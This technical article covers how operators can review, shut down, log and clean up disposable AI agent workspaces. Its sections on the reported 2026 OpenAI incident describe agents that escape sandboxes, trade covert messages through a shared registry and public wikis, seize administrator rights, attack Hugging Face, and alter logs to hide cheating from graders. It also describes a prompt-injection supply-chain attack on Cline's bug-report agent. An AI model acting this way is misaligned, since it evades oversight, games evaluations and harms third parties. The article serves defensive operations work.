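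Passing the existing tests is weak evidence of safety. In *CyberDual*, reviewers that missed an attack had run the project's test suite more often than those that caught it, and the suite usually passed. Writing new tests was correlated with catching attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. This doesn't show that writing tests helped, because a reviewer that already suspects code is more likely to test it.

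New tests are easy to write for the date repair. The control plane could run the repaired function on every day of a 30-year period, about 11,000 dates, and check the results against an independent calendar program. A function that works only for 31 January would fail this test.

### When agents write more than people can review

Agents produce code faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

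Code from people who run many agents at once gets even less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For people running many agents, the rate was below 30%. This group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents don't explain the whole gap.

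*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that agents should replace human inspection of code. It cites, in part, a benchmark on which the share of real software issues that agents could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. That benchmark measures writing code, though, which is a different skill from finding someone else's hidden mistakes. A study by He and colleagues offers better support. It found that the share of changes a company later reversed did not rise as human review declined. However, a backdoor that nobody had found would not have led to a reversal.

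For now, people and models together catch more bugs than either alone. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, human reviewers and Claude Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. The human share was 50% by design, because the researchers chose half the bugs from those that people had caught before merging and half from those they had missed. The combined figure depends on that choice, but people did find some bugs that the model missed.

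Operators can also export less code, which leaves less to review. The same study found that the odds of detecting a bug were 41% lower when a change was one standard deviation larger than average on a logarithmic scale. A reviewer that catches 72% of bugs in an average change would catch about 60% in the larger one. The odds were a further 20% lower for each additional kind of file in the change, such as tests or settings. These are correlations too, but *CyberDual* includes a direct comparison. On the same 143 attacks, Claude Sonnet 5 caught 80% when given the full series of changes and 90% when given only those the attacker had altered and those that depended on them. In real projects, a reviewer usually can't know which changes an attacker altered. With a disposable workspace, the operator at least knows which changes came from the agent and can have them reviewed separately.

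Exporting less from the sandbox leaves less code to review. If a job exports only a pass-or-fail result, there is no code to review at all. For the date repair, the reviewer has to read one function and decide whether to accept one new package. A narrow export does not make the code that is still exported any safer, and splitting a large change into 20 small patches does not reduce the number of lines to read.

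## What does it take to end a job completely?

Even a job that exports only a pass-or-fail result leaves a machine, a disk and perhaps an access key behind. Cloud services manage these separately, so deleting one often leaves the others in place.

### Stopping, pausing and deleting

| Action | What it ends | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| End a process | That process | All files and other processes, including any that it started in the background |
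| Pause the machine | Nothing permanently | Processes, memory and files, all ready to continue |
| Stop the machine | All processes and the contents of memory | The disk |
| Delete the machine | The machine and any disk that belongs to it | Disks that somebody created separately, and snapshots |
| Delete the storage | Access to the disk's contents | Snapshots, backups and exported copies |

Companies use these words differently. E2B's file-only "pause" ends every process in the sandbox, which the table calls stopping. The hosting company Railway calls this "sleeping". According to Railway's *cloud agents*, closing the connection to an agent's machine leaves the machine running, sleeping ends the processes but keeps the files, and deleting the agent removes its disk. So if a developer closes the laptop after the date repair, the machine keeps running, along with any background process the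 date library started.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gives each sandbox a name. An idle sandbox goes to sleep, and a request using its name wakes it. A control plane that reuses names could send a new job to an old sandbox, so every job needs a new sandbox name.

Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* shows how a disk can remain after its sandbox is deleted. The service runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. In one arrangement, an administrator creates a disk with a fixed name, and the sandbox's configuration refers to it. Deleting the sandbox detaches the disk without destroying it. When somebody creates a new sandbox from the same configuration, Google attaches the disk again, and a file from the first session is still there, as an altered test program would be.

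Google's "ephemeral" arrangement defines the disk as part of the sandbox, so deleting the sandbox also destroys the disk. The command is the same in both cases, but a few lines written before the job started determine what it removes. Deleting snapshots takes another command. To clean up after Google's example of saving and restoring a disk, the operator has to delete two sandboxes, two disks, a snapshot and the snapshot settings.

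The disk can also disappear while the job continues. In *Ultra Cloud Agent VM recycled 4× in 2h (disk wiped)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that the service replaced an agent's machine four times in about two hours. The agent's status stayed at "running", but its terminal sessions, caches and secrets were gone, and the dashboard gave no reason. Each new machine's log contained a message that Linux writes after a virtual machine is restored or cloned, so the replacements probably started from a snapshot. The user also cites a similar case in which someone lost logs and artifacts. These are users' accounts, but they are a good reason to collect results before anything can remove the machine.

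### A shutdown sequence

The following order suits most jobs.

1. *Stop new work.* The control plane refuses further commands and further requests to the model. Otherwise the agent could start new processes while the control plane is ending the old ones.
2. *Cut the network.* Background processes are still running and could send out data or change a shared service. The control plane blocks traffic from outside the sandbox, because an agent with full rights inside it could remove a block there.
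3. *Collect artifacts and evidence.* In an ordinary job, the control plane ends all processes and exports the patch. If something looks suspicious, it pauses the machine and saves the memory first, because ending the processes destroys what they held.
4. *Revoke credentials.* With the network cut, nothing in the sandbox can use them. The control plane therefore has time to check the logs for keys that the agent found or created, besides the ones it received.
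5. *Destroy the machine.* This comes before the storage because a running machine can still write to its disk. Kubernetes postpones deleting a disk while a sandbox is using it.
6. *Delete or clear the storage.* This includes separately created disks and any snapshots that nobody has decided to keep.
7. *Confirm from the control plane.* The control plane asks the cloud provider which machines, disks and snapshots still exist. A success message from the delete command may mean only that the provider accepted the request.

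One exception concerns the fourth step. If a key may already have left the sandbox, the operator should revoke it immediately, because cutting the sandbox's network does not stop someone with a copy from using it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Control Channel* documents several commands for stopping tests in Inspect, the institute's software for evaluating models. "Drain" starts no new attempts but lets current ones finish. "Pause" also starts no new attempts, and an extra option holds the current ones. "Cancel" ends a task. Draining suits routine maintenance, but it would let a hostile agent keep running for as long as it wanted.

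The control plane may crash halfway through the sequence, so it should record each completed step and be able to repeat any step safely. If the export fails, the control plane can leave the machine paused and offline for a fixed time, such as an hour, while somebody investigates.

### Time limits and abandoned sandboxes

Some jobs never reach the shutdown sequence. An agent may wait forever for a frozen test, or the control plane may crash just after starting a machine and lose track of it.

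A hard time limit, such as the 59 minutes that GitHub allows its cloud agent, ends a job even if a test has frozen. The control plane has to measure the time itself, because a clock inside the sandbox may be wrong after a restore and an agent may be able to change it. A limit on idle time is weaker, because a background process or a stray request can keep the machine active indefinitely, and some services only put an idle machine to sleep.

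To find lost machines, the operator needs a separate cleanup process that compares the cloud provider's full list of sandboxes, disks and snapshots with the control plane's list of active jobs. The process runs the shutdown sequence on anything in the provider's list that doesn't belong to an active job.

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs a day and 1% of them end without cleanup. After 30 days, 300 abandoned sandboxes with 10 GB disks would take up 3,000 GB. With a 60-minute limit and a cleanup every 10 minutes, no sandbox would last much longer than 70 minutes.

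The cleanup process can also delete too much. It should wait a few minutes before treating an unknown machine as abandoned, because the control plane may have just created it. It also has to keep snapshots that investigators have set aside and disks meant to outlast their sandboxes. The agent must not be able to edit the list of exceptions, or it could protect its own machine from deletion.

### Things the job created elsewhere

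An agent with the right permissions can create a branch, a database, a user account or another machine. Destroying the sandbox leaves all of these in place.

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which agents got out of their sandboxes, shows how much agents can leave behind. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the models had created. They also disabled 311 repositories in an internal package service, which the agents had used to exchange messages. The agents had also set up load balancers, which pass internet traffic on to other machines, and these may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems.

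A control plane can label everything it creates with the job's number, but an agent that creates something itself can leave the label out. If every job has its own credential, the cloud provider's audit log is more reliable because it records what each credential was used for. An operator can also give each job a separate cloud account and delete the account afterward. For the date repair, the simplest solution is to give the agent no permission to create anything outside the sandbox.

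Even a large cleanup can easily miss something. By July 23, OpenAI's teams had reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind the incident were shut down. On July 29, they found another, low-traffic version from the same family and shut it down too. A cleanup that relies on each team's report tends to miss the least-used systems, so the final check should use a central list of everything that is running.

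### Credentials that keep working

An access key copied from a sandbox still works after the sandbox is destroyed. Railway's machines, for example, come with command-line tools already logged in to the user's account, so a single job could expose the account's credentials.

If a one-hour token is issued at the start of a 10-minute job, a thief can use it for another 50 minutes after the job ends, unless the control plane revokes it then. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the July incident, recommends short lifetimes, minimal permissions, and monitoring how machine accounts behave.

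Some tokens are hard to revoke one by one because a service may check only their digital signature, without asking the issuer whether they are still valid. The issuer can either wait for a token to expire or replace the signing key, which invalidates every token signed with the old key. Replacing the key is essential if an attacker has obtained it. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze, the agents took such a key from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They could then produce valid tokens of their own, so revoking the ones they had stolen would not have locked them out.

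Ending the job's access is much simpler when a proxy, such as Cloudflare's, holds the credential outside the sandbox, because the control plane only has to remove the job's rule from the proxy. However, any new key or account the agent created while it had access would still work.

Credentials can also remain in a product's settings. In Claude Code on the web, each session runs in a cloud environment, Anthropic's term for a saved configuration that includes environment variables and setup scripts. A password in one of those variables is stored outside the session, so ending the session does not remove it.

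### Clearing memory and disks for the next job

A new job may receive the same physical memory or disk space that an earlier job used. Linux fills memory with zeros before giving it to another program, so a new microVM normally can't read the earlier job's data. But a host that runs short of memory may move some of its contents to disk, where a copy can remain. This feature is called swap, and hosts that run untrusted code should turn it off or encrypt it.

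Reusing a machine that is still running is riskier, because nothing clears its memory between jobs. Google's documentation describes a pool of five standby sandboxes with empty disks, which lets jobs start in under a second. A pool like this stays clean only if no sandbox returns to it after running a job.

Deleting a file or a virtual disk usually removes only the record of where the data is. The data stays until something overwrites it. Large cloud providers generally prevent the next customer from reading it, but an operator that divides its own disks among sandboxes must do this itself. It can overwrite the space with zeros, which takes about 20 seconds for 10 GB at 500 MB per second. It is faster to encrypt each job's disk with a separate key and destroy the key at the end. This also makes forgotten copies, including snapshots, unreadable if they were encrypted with that key. The key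 has to stay outside the sandbox, or a memory snapshot might preserve it.

### Emergency stops

An operator sometimes has to stop an agent before finding out what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how a halt order stops a job. Each job receives an ID from Control Room when it starts and sends the ID with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a halt order, Control Room denies permission. The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions, to handle the large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

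If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests, so an agent that disabled it would lose its own access to the engines. However, this also means that a fault in Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continually searches its systems for engines running without the check.

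Stopping the model does not stop the sandbox. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's own processes may continue after Control Room has withdrawn permission. If the agent in the example job had started a script that copied files to an outside server, the script would keep running. The operator therefore has to order the control plane separately to cut the sandbox's network and pause the machine. Pausing the machine is better than destroying it at this point because pausing also stops every process but keeps the evidence.

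The 35 seconds start at the halt order, but deciding to give it can take much longer. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox's network restrictions. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

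According to noze's summary, there were 7,677 actions on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, an average of 5.3 per minute. At that rate, agents would take about three actions in 35 seconds and about 800 in two and a half hours.

A rule for doubtful cases therefore matters more than a faster switch. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff had linked suspicious network activity to a running evaluation but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that teams receiving a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the rate above, about 160 actions could still happen in that time. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

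### Logs that have to exist before the deletion

Destroying a workspace also destroys the evidence of what happened in it. This doesn't matter for most jobs, but after an attack the operator needs to know what the agent read, changed and sent out.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days of the July intrusion. The company relied mainly on the agent's own logs, which were on an outside code sandbox the agent had used as a base, and matched them with logs from Hugging Face's systems. Much of this record would have been lost if somebody had promptly destroyed the sandbox and its logs.

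| Record | What it told Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Commands from the outside sandbox | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Logs from its own servers and programming interface | Which of those commands had an effect on its systems |
| Network flow logs, which show who exchanged how much data with whom | Nobody had copied out data in bulk from an internal database |
| History of its source code | The review found no unauthorized changes |
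| Expected hashes of its published software | The packages and container images were unchanged |

Three of these records helped establish what had not happened, which is often what customers most want to know. An operator of disposable workspaces needs similar records for each job, along with the conversation with the model, a list of the credentials the job received, and a log of the control plane's actions.

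The logs have to leave the sandbox while the job is running, because an agent may delete them before it finishes. Willison notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that the agent at Hugging Face finished by cleaning up after itself. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received.

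OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for training runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one is to keep agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can tamper with, such as write-once storage. This protects the records from both the agent and accidental edits by staff.

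Logs also need enough detail for investigators to work from. The agent at Hugging Face had compressed and scrambled its messages, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets it had taken. Investigators found the rest after reproducing the scrambling method. They could not have found them if the logs had contained only a summary of each message. But detailed logs also contain secrets, so they need their own strict access rules.

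Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody linked them. Operators can make related events easier to link by including the job's ID in every record, so that a single search finds the job's commands, network connections and credential use.

Investigators also need tools that can handle the volume of evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analyzed the intrusion largely with AI. According to Noze's summary, the company first tried commercial models, but their safety rules treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. An operator should find out before an incident whether its preferred model will do this work.

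### Keeping a suspicious workspace

Logs can miss a program that ran only in memory or a file that the agent never displayed, so the only copy may be in the workspace. If there are signs of an attack, the operator should save a snapshot before destroying the machine. These signs include a monitor's alert, repeated attempts to reach blocked addresses, the use of a credential that the job never received, and changes to the test program.

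OpenAI did something similar on July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over its package service. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running the next day, so preserving evidence need not delay recovery much. Preserved evidence also helped later that month. When OpenAI removed files that agents had stored in an account at another company, it kept copies, and responders found Hugging Face credentials in them. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own intrusion, which was part of the evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

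A snapshot of this kind may contain working malware and secrets, so it needs quarantine. The operator encrypts it, stores it in a separate account, and lets only named investigators open it, on a machine without network access. The control plane must block ordinary jobs from starting from it. Before anyone opens the snapshot, the operator should revoke every credential it might contain. Each snapshot also needs an owner and a deletion date, or dangerous workspaces will accumulate in quarantine.

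How long to keep the evidence depends on how long an attack can go unnoticed. OpenAI's agents wrote their first known file to the package service on April 20, and the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, 91 days later. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the first two months of them. Logs are small, so six months seems a sensible minimum.

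Snapshots are much larger. Saving 2 GB of memory from each of 1,000 daily jobs would take 60 TB of storage for every 30 days, while saving only the most suspicious 1% would take 600 GB. Hugging Face published its timeline 14 days after the last action it had recovered, using AI for much of the analysis. Keeping snapshots for 30 days would therefore give investigators time to examine each one and decide whether they still need it. If they don't, the control plane deletes it and checks with the storage provider that no copy remains.

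## What survives when the machine is destroyed?

Anything a job wrote to a shared service remains after the control plane deletes the job's machine, disk, snapshots and credentials. In the example job, the agent gets the date library from a package registry that a thousand other sandboxes may use. If the agent can store a file in that registry, later agents can read it after the sandbox is destroyed. OpenAI's 2026 incident began with this weakness, two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

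### One registry behind every sandbox

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container. Many of the containers had no internet access, but agents still needed software packages. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package registry, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the containers. According to OpenAI, many jobs used the same credential for the registry, and agents could use it to store files as well as download them. Each agent had its own files and processes, but they all shared the registry.

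On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried to get internet access through the registry. The attempt failed but left a file there. On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that was unavailable. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it stored a note in the registry: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From May 13, other agents examining the registry found notes like this one and added their own.

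The agents wrote the notes with a credential that OpenAI had given them, on a service that OpenAI wanted them to use, so the notes did not depend on a software flaw. OpenAI found that such exchanges often begin when an agent leaves a note for itself as external memory. Another agent finds the note, infers that other agents are present, and replies. Telling agents not to send messages may therefore not be enough, because the first agent may not intend its note as a message.

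Later steps did break through security boundaries. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the registry, partly by using information from the notes, and on June 26 they gained administrator rights over the registry. Every agent that read the notes could build on each success.

### A clean registry for two days

Heavy agent activity made the registry unavailable on July 4. By July 6, OpenAI had replaced it with a new installation, removed the shared credential from new jobs and restricted the requests agents could make. Replacing the registry also erased the notes, but this was unintended because the leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been using the registry as a message board.

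Emptying the shared store did not stop agents from leaving messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the first agents METR studied started at about 21:00 UTC that day, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, after six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI dates the first message on the new registry to 16:01 UTC on July 8, about 19 hours after those agents started. The agents no longer had the shared credential, but METR explains that the permissions needed to install packages were enough to let them write messages, now as folder names.

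Agents could still leave things in the registry that others could see, and many still had tasks they could not complete, the same conditions that had led to the first board. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. In the first message on the main board, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas.

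### What agents left for one another

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The figures are approximate. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyze the records, and warns that the analysis may contain errors that nobody caught.

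The board let work continue after its founder, an agent, ran out of budget. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent appeared with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder posted an encoded file with its findings. The new agent skipped an inspection that the founder had recorded there as done, and went on to coordinate hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods.

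Agents also obtained information from jobs that had finished. A job ended when its agent submitted an answer, so several agents left scripts running that would post to the board during grading, to learn how the evaluation graded their work. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the grading program.

An isolated agent has little reason to run an experiment that may crash its own sandbox, since it gains nothing if the crash ends its job. With the board, other agents could learn from the crash. METR describes agents near the end of their budgets running such experiments at the request of other agents. Some crashed or ended their own runs but gave the others useful information.

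The clearest case of contamination between jobs came on July 19. Agents from a different model, in a separate evaluation run, found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the registry, and used them to regain administrator access. Replacing every sandbox would not have prevented this, because the key and code were in the registry. OpenAI notes that the later agents did not need to keep a hidden program running in the system, since they could use what they found to create new credentials.

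During the attack, between July 11 and July 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concludes that most of them were mainly trying to learn how the grading program worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Most agents already had the correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained them, and they spread this mistake through the board. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores.

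### Missed warnings and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI had several chances to recognize the message board earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In late June, on-call staff found that an evaluation was using the registry as an improvised message board but let it continue. The leaders who handled the July outage still did not know how significant the messages were when OpenAI restarted the evaluations.

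Looking at the registry's contents might have been enough to spot the unusual use. The part that served as the main board in July eventually held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. From an initial inspection of the rest, METR estimates that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use. An operator who monitors only the sandboxes can miss a pattern like this because it appears in the registry they share.

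OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It based that estimate on its own tests on past records, run after investigators knew what to look for.

On July 20, OpenAI blocked research containers from accessing the registry, and it later removed the registry from that environment. It also required a microVM for every research sandbox and, at first, denied all outgoing network access. It has since adopted two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk jobs, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those jobs can reach. Removing the registry is the change most relevant to the notes, because agents in separate microVMs could still exchange them through a shared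 registry.

### Websites that belong to somebody else

An operator that can empty its own registry still has no way to empty a website someone else runs. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes a case that came to light in September. Agents with internet access, working on some kind of web research test, discovered that they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there.

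Fortune (2026) reports that the agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and left more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites, and describes the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's".

Blocking edits would not close every channel of this kind, because a request that only reads a page can still leave text where others will find it. Fortune also reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their database queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could see.

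### Behavior learned in training

The July agents may also have retained something from the first message board through their model's training. OpenAI says it trained the model behind the new board while agents were using the old one. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging*, a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that a training run for a "highly persistent" model began on June 11. That model had access to the registry and to messages left by earlier models.

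In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The control plane can destroy each sandbox as soon as the attempt ends, but the record of the attempt and its score are already stored elsewhere. Training uses them to update the model, which then runs in every later sandbox.

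Suppose the date repair is a training task and the agent copies the finished function from another agent's note. The job exports a pass that looks the same as one from an agent that wrote the function itself. If this happens in thousands of jobs, training rewards the model for looking for notes.

OpenAI found signs of such an effect when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also probed the infrastructure around them more often as training went on. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced these habits and "likely" made it more evident to the model that it could use the registry as a message board.

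The evidence shows that the behavior increased during training, but not that training caused the July board. In May, agents had the idea without an existing board to learn from. OpenAI believes they generalized from exercises in which agents collaborate through an official tool. Conditions in July also encouraged the idea, and with tens of thousands of agents running, only one had to think of it. In METR's account, the agent that founded the main board seems to have rediscovered the idea rather than remembered it. The agent found that it could create folders in the registry, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and asked for help only after hours of failing to solve its task. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board earlier that day.

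A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, give only one access to a message board during training, and compare how often each starts a board in a clean environment. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a comparison. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, and it could not run the model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The evidence also concerns a general tendency, and none of the published evidence shows a model recalling a particular note or password from an earlier job. Later instructions can weaken the tendency. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when the models run with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products.

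OpenAI nevertheless acted on the possibility that the model might have kept learned habits. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model and of other models derived from it. It is also changing how it trains later models, rewarding them for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and using exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions. Removing a learned habit takes longer than the few minutes needed to erase a message board, because it requires more training and then tests to check whether the training worked.

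### How a bug-report agent could reach Cline's releases

Contamination can pass through a shared store even if no agent reads a message there, as the company behind the coding agent Cline discovered in early 2026. On December 21, 2025, it had added an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could manipulate this agent through prompt injection until February 9, when the researcher made the problem public.

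Cline's sorting job could read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but it did not have the keys for publishing new versions of Cline. The nightly release job did have them, and the two jobs shared a build cache. An attacker who controlled the sorting agent could put altered files in the cache. The release job would then load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the keys.

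A new machine for the release job would not have helped, because the job fetched the altered files after it started. The sorting job did not need to use the cache for its own work. According to Cline, GitHub makes a repository's cache available to all of that repository's automated jobs, including those that don't explicitly use caching.

Willison explains that both jobs looked for cached packages under the same name, which GitHub computed from the project's list of required packages. The name did not depend on the contents of the stored files, so it stayed the same if somebody changed them.

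Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that eight days after Khan's article, an unknown attacker published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. For eight hours, it installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the machine of every developer who updated. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* adds that the attacker used a publishing token that was still valid, reportedly obtained through the sorting agent and the cache. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token the same day, and said that OpenClaw was not malicious. The attacker could have used the same access to install much more harmful software.

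Angular, a widely used framework for building websites, had a weakness similar to Cline's. In March 2026, Khan described how an attacker could also use a GitHub build cache to get into Angular's supply chain.

OpenAI's agents tried something similar in July. One agent made the registry store, under a trusted image's name, a container image that the agent controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the false image. If one had, its container would have started from a state prepared by an earlier agent and lost the protection of a clean base image.

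### Notes, summaries and saved memory

Many agent products deliberately save text for later jobs. An agent may keep a memory file with facts about a project, or write a summary of its conversation for the next session. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, software may also replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which is known as compaction. If the control plane copies such text into a new sandbox, it also copies any false statements or planted instructions the text contains.

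A summary can make a planted instruction harder to recognize. Suppose the date library's documentation claims that the project's tests need open internet access. The agent's summary may say only, "Tests need internet access." The next agent sees a note from the previous agent and has no way to tell that the claim came from third-party documentation.

In a Codex experiment that NVIDIA reported to OpenAI in 2025, hostile text distorted a model's summary. The summary was for human readers, but a model writing notes for another agent could make a similar mistake.

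An agent may also distort its own record. OpenAI's models sometimes abused compaction to try to hide cheating from automatic graders. OpenAI still had intact logs, but a control plane that passes on only the compacted summary would not preserve them.

Notes saved outside a sandbox can survive a reset, as happened with the ExploitGym agents. Their containers sometimes returned to an earlier state without warning, which also removed the agents' recent memory. METR says the agents apparently responded by backing up their notes on the message board. One agent later found messages there that it had written but did not remember sending, so it could read back information that the reset had removed from the sandbox.

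The founder also passed a mistake on to its successor. It wrote in its handover message that the grader would be strict about how an agent had found its answer. The successor accepted this and organized days of work around it, although OpenAI's grader did not check this.

The incident shows that agents act on notes from earlier jobs without confirming them. The effect may also be hard to undo, because few designs for agents with lasting memory include a rollback mechanism. These agents improvised their memory on a service meant for something else, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary memory feature passes on harmful instructions.

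Operators can treat saved memory like any other artifact. In the example job, the control plane could check a note such as "this project requires the date library, version 2.4" against the package list before accepting it, and reject free-form advice. As with snapshots, if operators record which job wrote each entry and from what source, they can delete everything a manipulated job added, along with later notes that relied on it.

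### Read-only stores, separate stores and clearing

Four measures would have limited the spread in these cases. The table applies them to OpenAI's registry and Cline's cache.

| Measure | Effect on OpenAI's registry | Effect on Cline's cache | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a trusted job can fill the store | Agents can't store notes | The sorting job can't add altered files | The trusted job may fetch a malicious package |
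| Each job has its own store | Other agents can't see an agent's notes | The release job never loads the sorting job's files | Jobs may still share some other service |
| Each job has its own credential | The log shows which job wrote a note | No effect if both credentials open the same cache | Requests that need no credential |
| The operator clears the store when jobs end | Later agents find no notes | The release job starts with an empty cache | Contact between jobs that run at the same time |

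A read-only store is the simplest choice for packages. A trusted job, with no agent in it, downloads every file on a list and checks its hash against the list. The job then puts the files in the store, where agents can download packages but not change them. If the date repair needs a library that isn't on the list, the agent has to ask for it, and the trusted job adds it after approval.

The service itself must be read-only, as well as the agent's credential. Many registries fetch a missing package when somebody first requests it and keep a copy, so a request can change the store. If agents can choose among 1,000 packages and others can see the order of the requests, each request conveys about 10 bits, and 26 requests are enough to convey a 256-bit key. To prevent this, the operator can fill the store in advance, turn off fetching on request, and hide the list of recent downloads from agents.

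Separate caches use more bandwidth and time. For the date repair, each job's library and temporary files come to about 10 MB, so 1,000 jobs with separate caches would download at most 10 GB. For a project with 2 GB of packages, they would download 2,000 GB. If that is too much, an operator could share a cache among jobs with the same level of trust. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers would then never share a cache with a job that publishes software, which also fits SLSA's rule that one build must not put false entries into another's cache. Release jobs are few enough that they can download everything again and check the hashes instead of sharing a cache.

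Giving each job its own credential helps mainly with tracing and revocation. METR had to search long transcripts to find out which agent had written a message, and a registry that recorded each job's credential could have shown this directly. But the service also has to refuse anonymous requests. After OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, the message board came back without it.

Clearing a store works only if no job is using it. On a busy platform, new jobs start before old ones finish, so the store may never be idle. Nightly clearing would also have come too late for the 53 agents that exchanged more than a thousand messages in three hours. It is more reliable to create a small store for each job, or for a group of jobs allowed to cooperate, and destroy it along with their sandboxes.

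An operator who also trains models on the results needs to check the records before using them for training. A job that used something left behind by another job should not be rewarded for it, even if its answer is correct. The check has to examine what the agent did, because the operator can't tell from the score alone where the answer came from.

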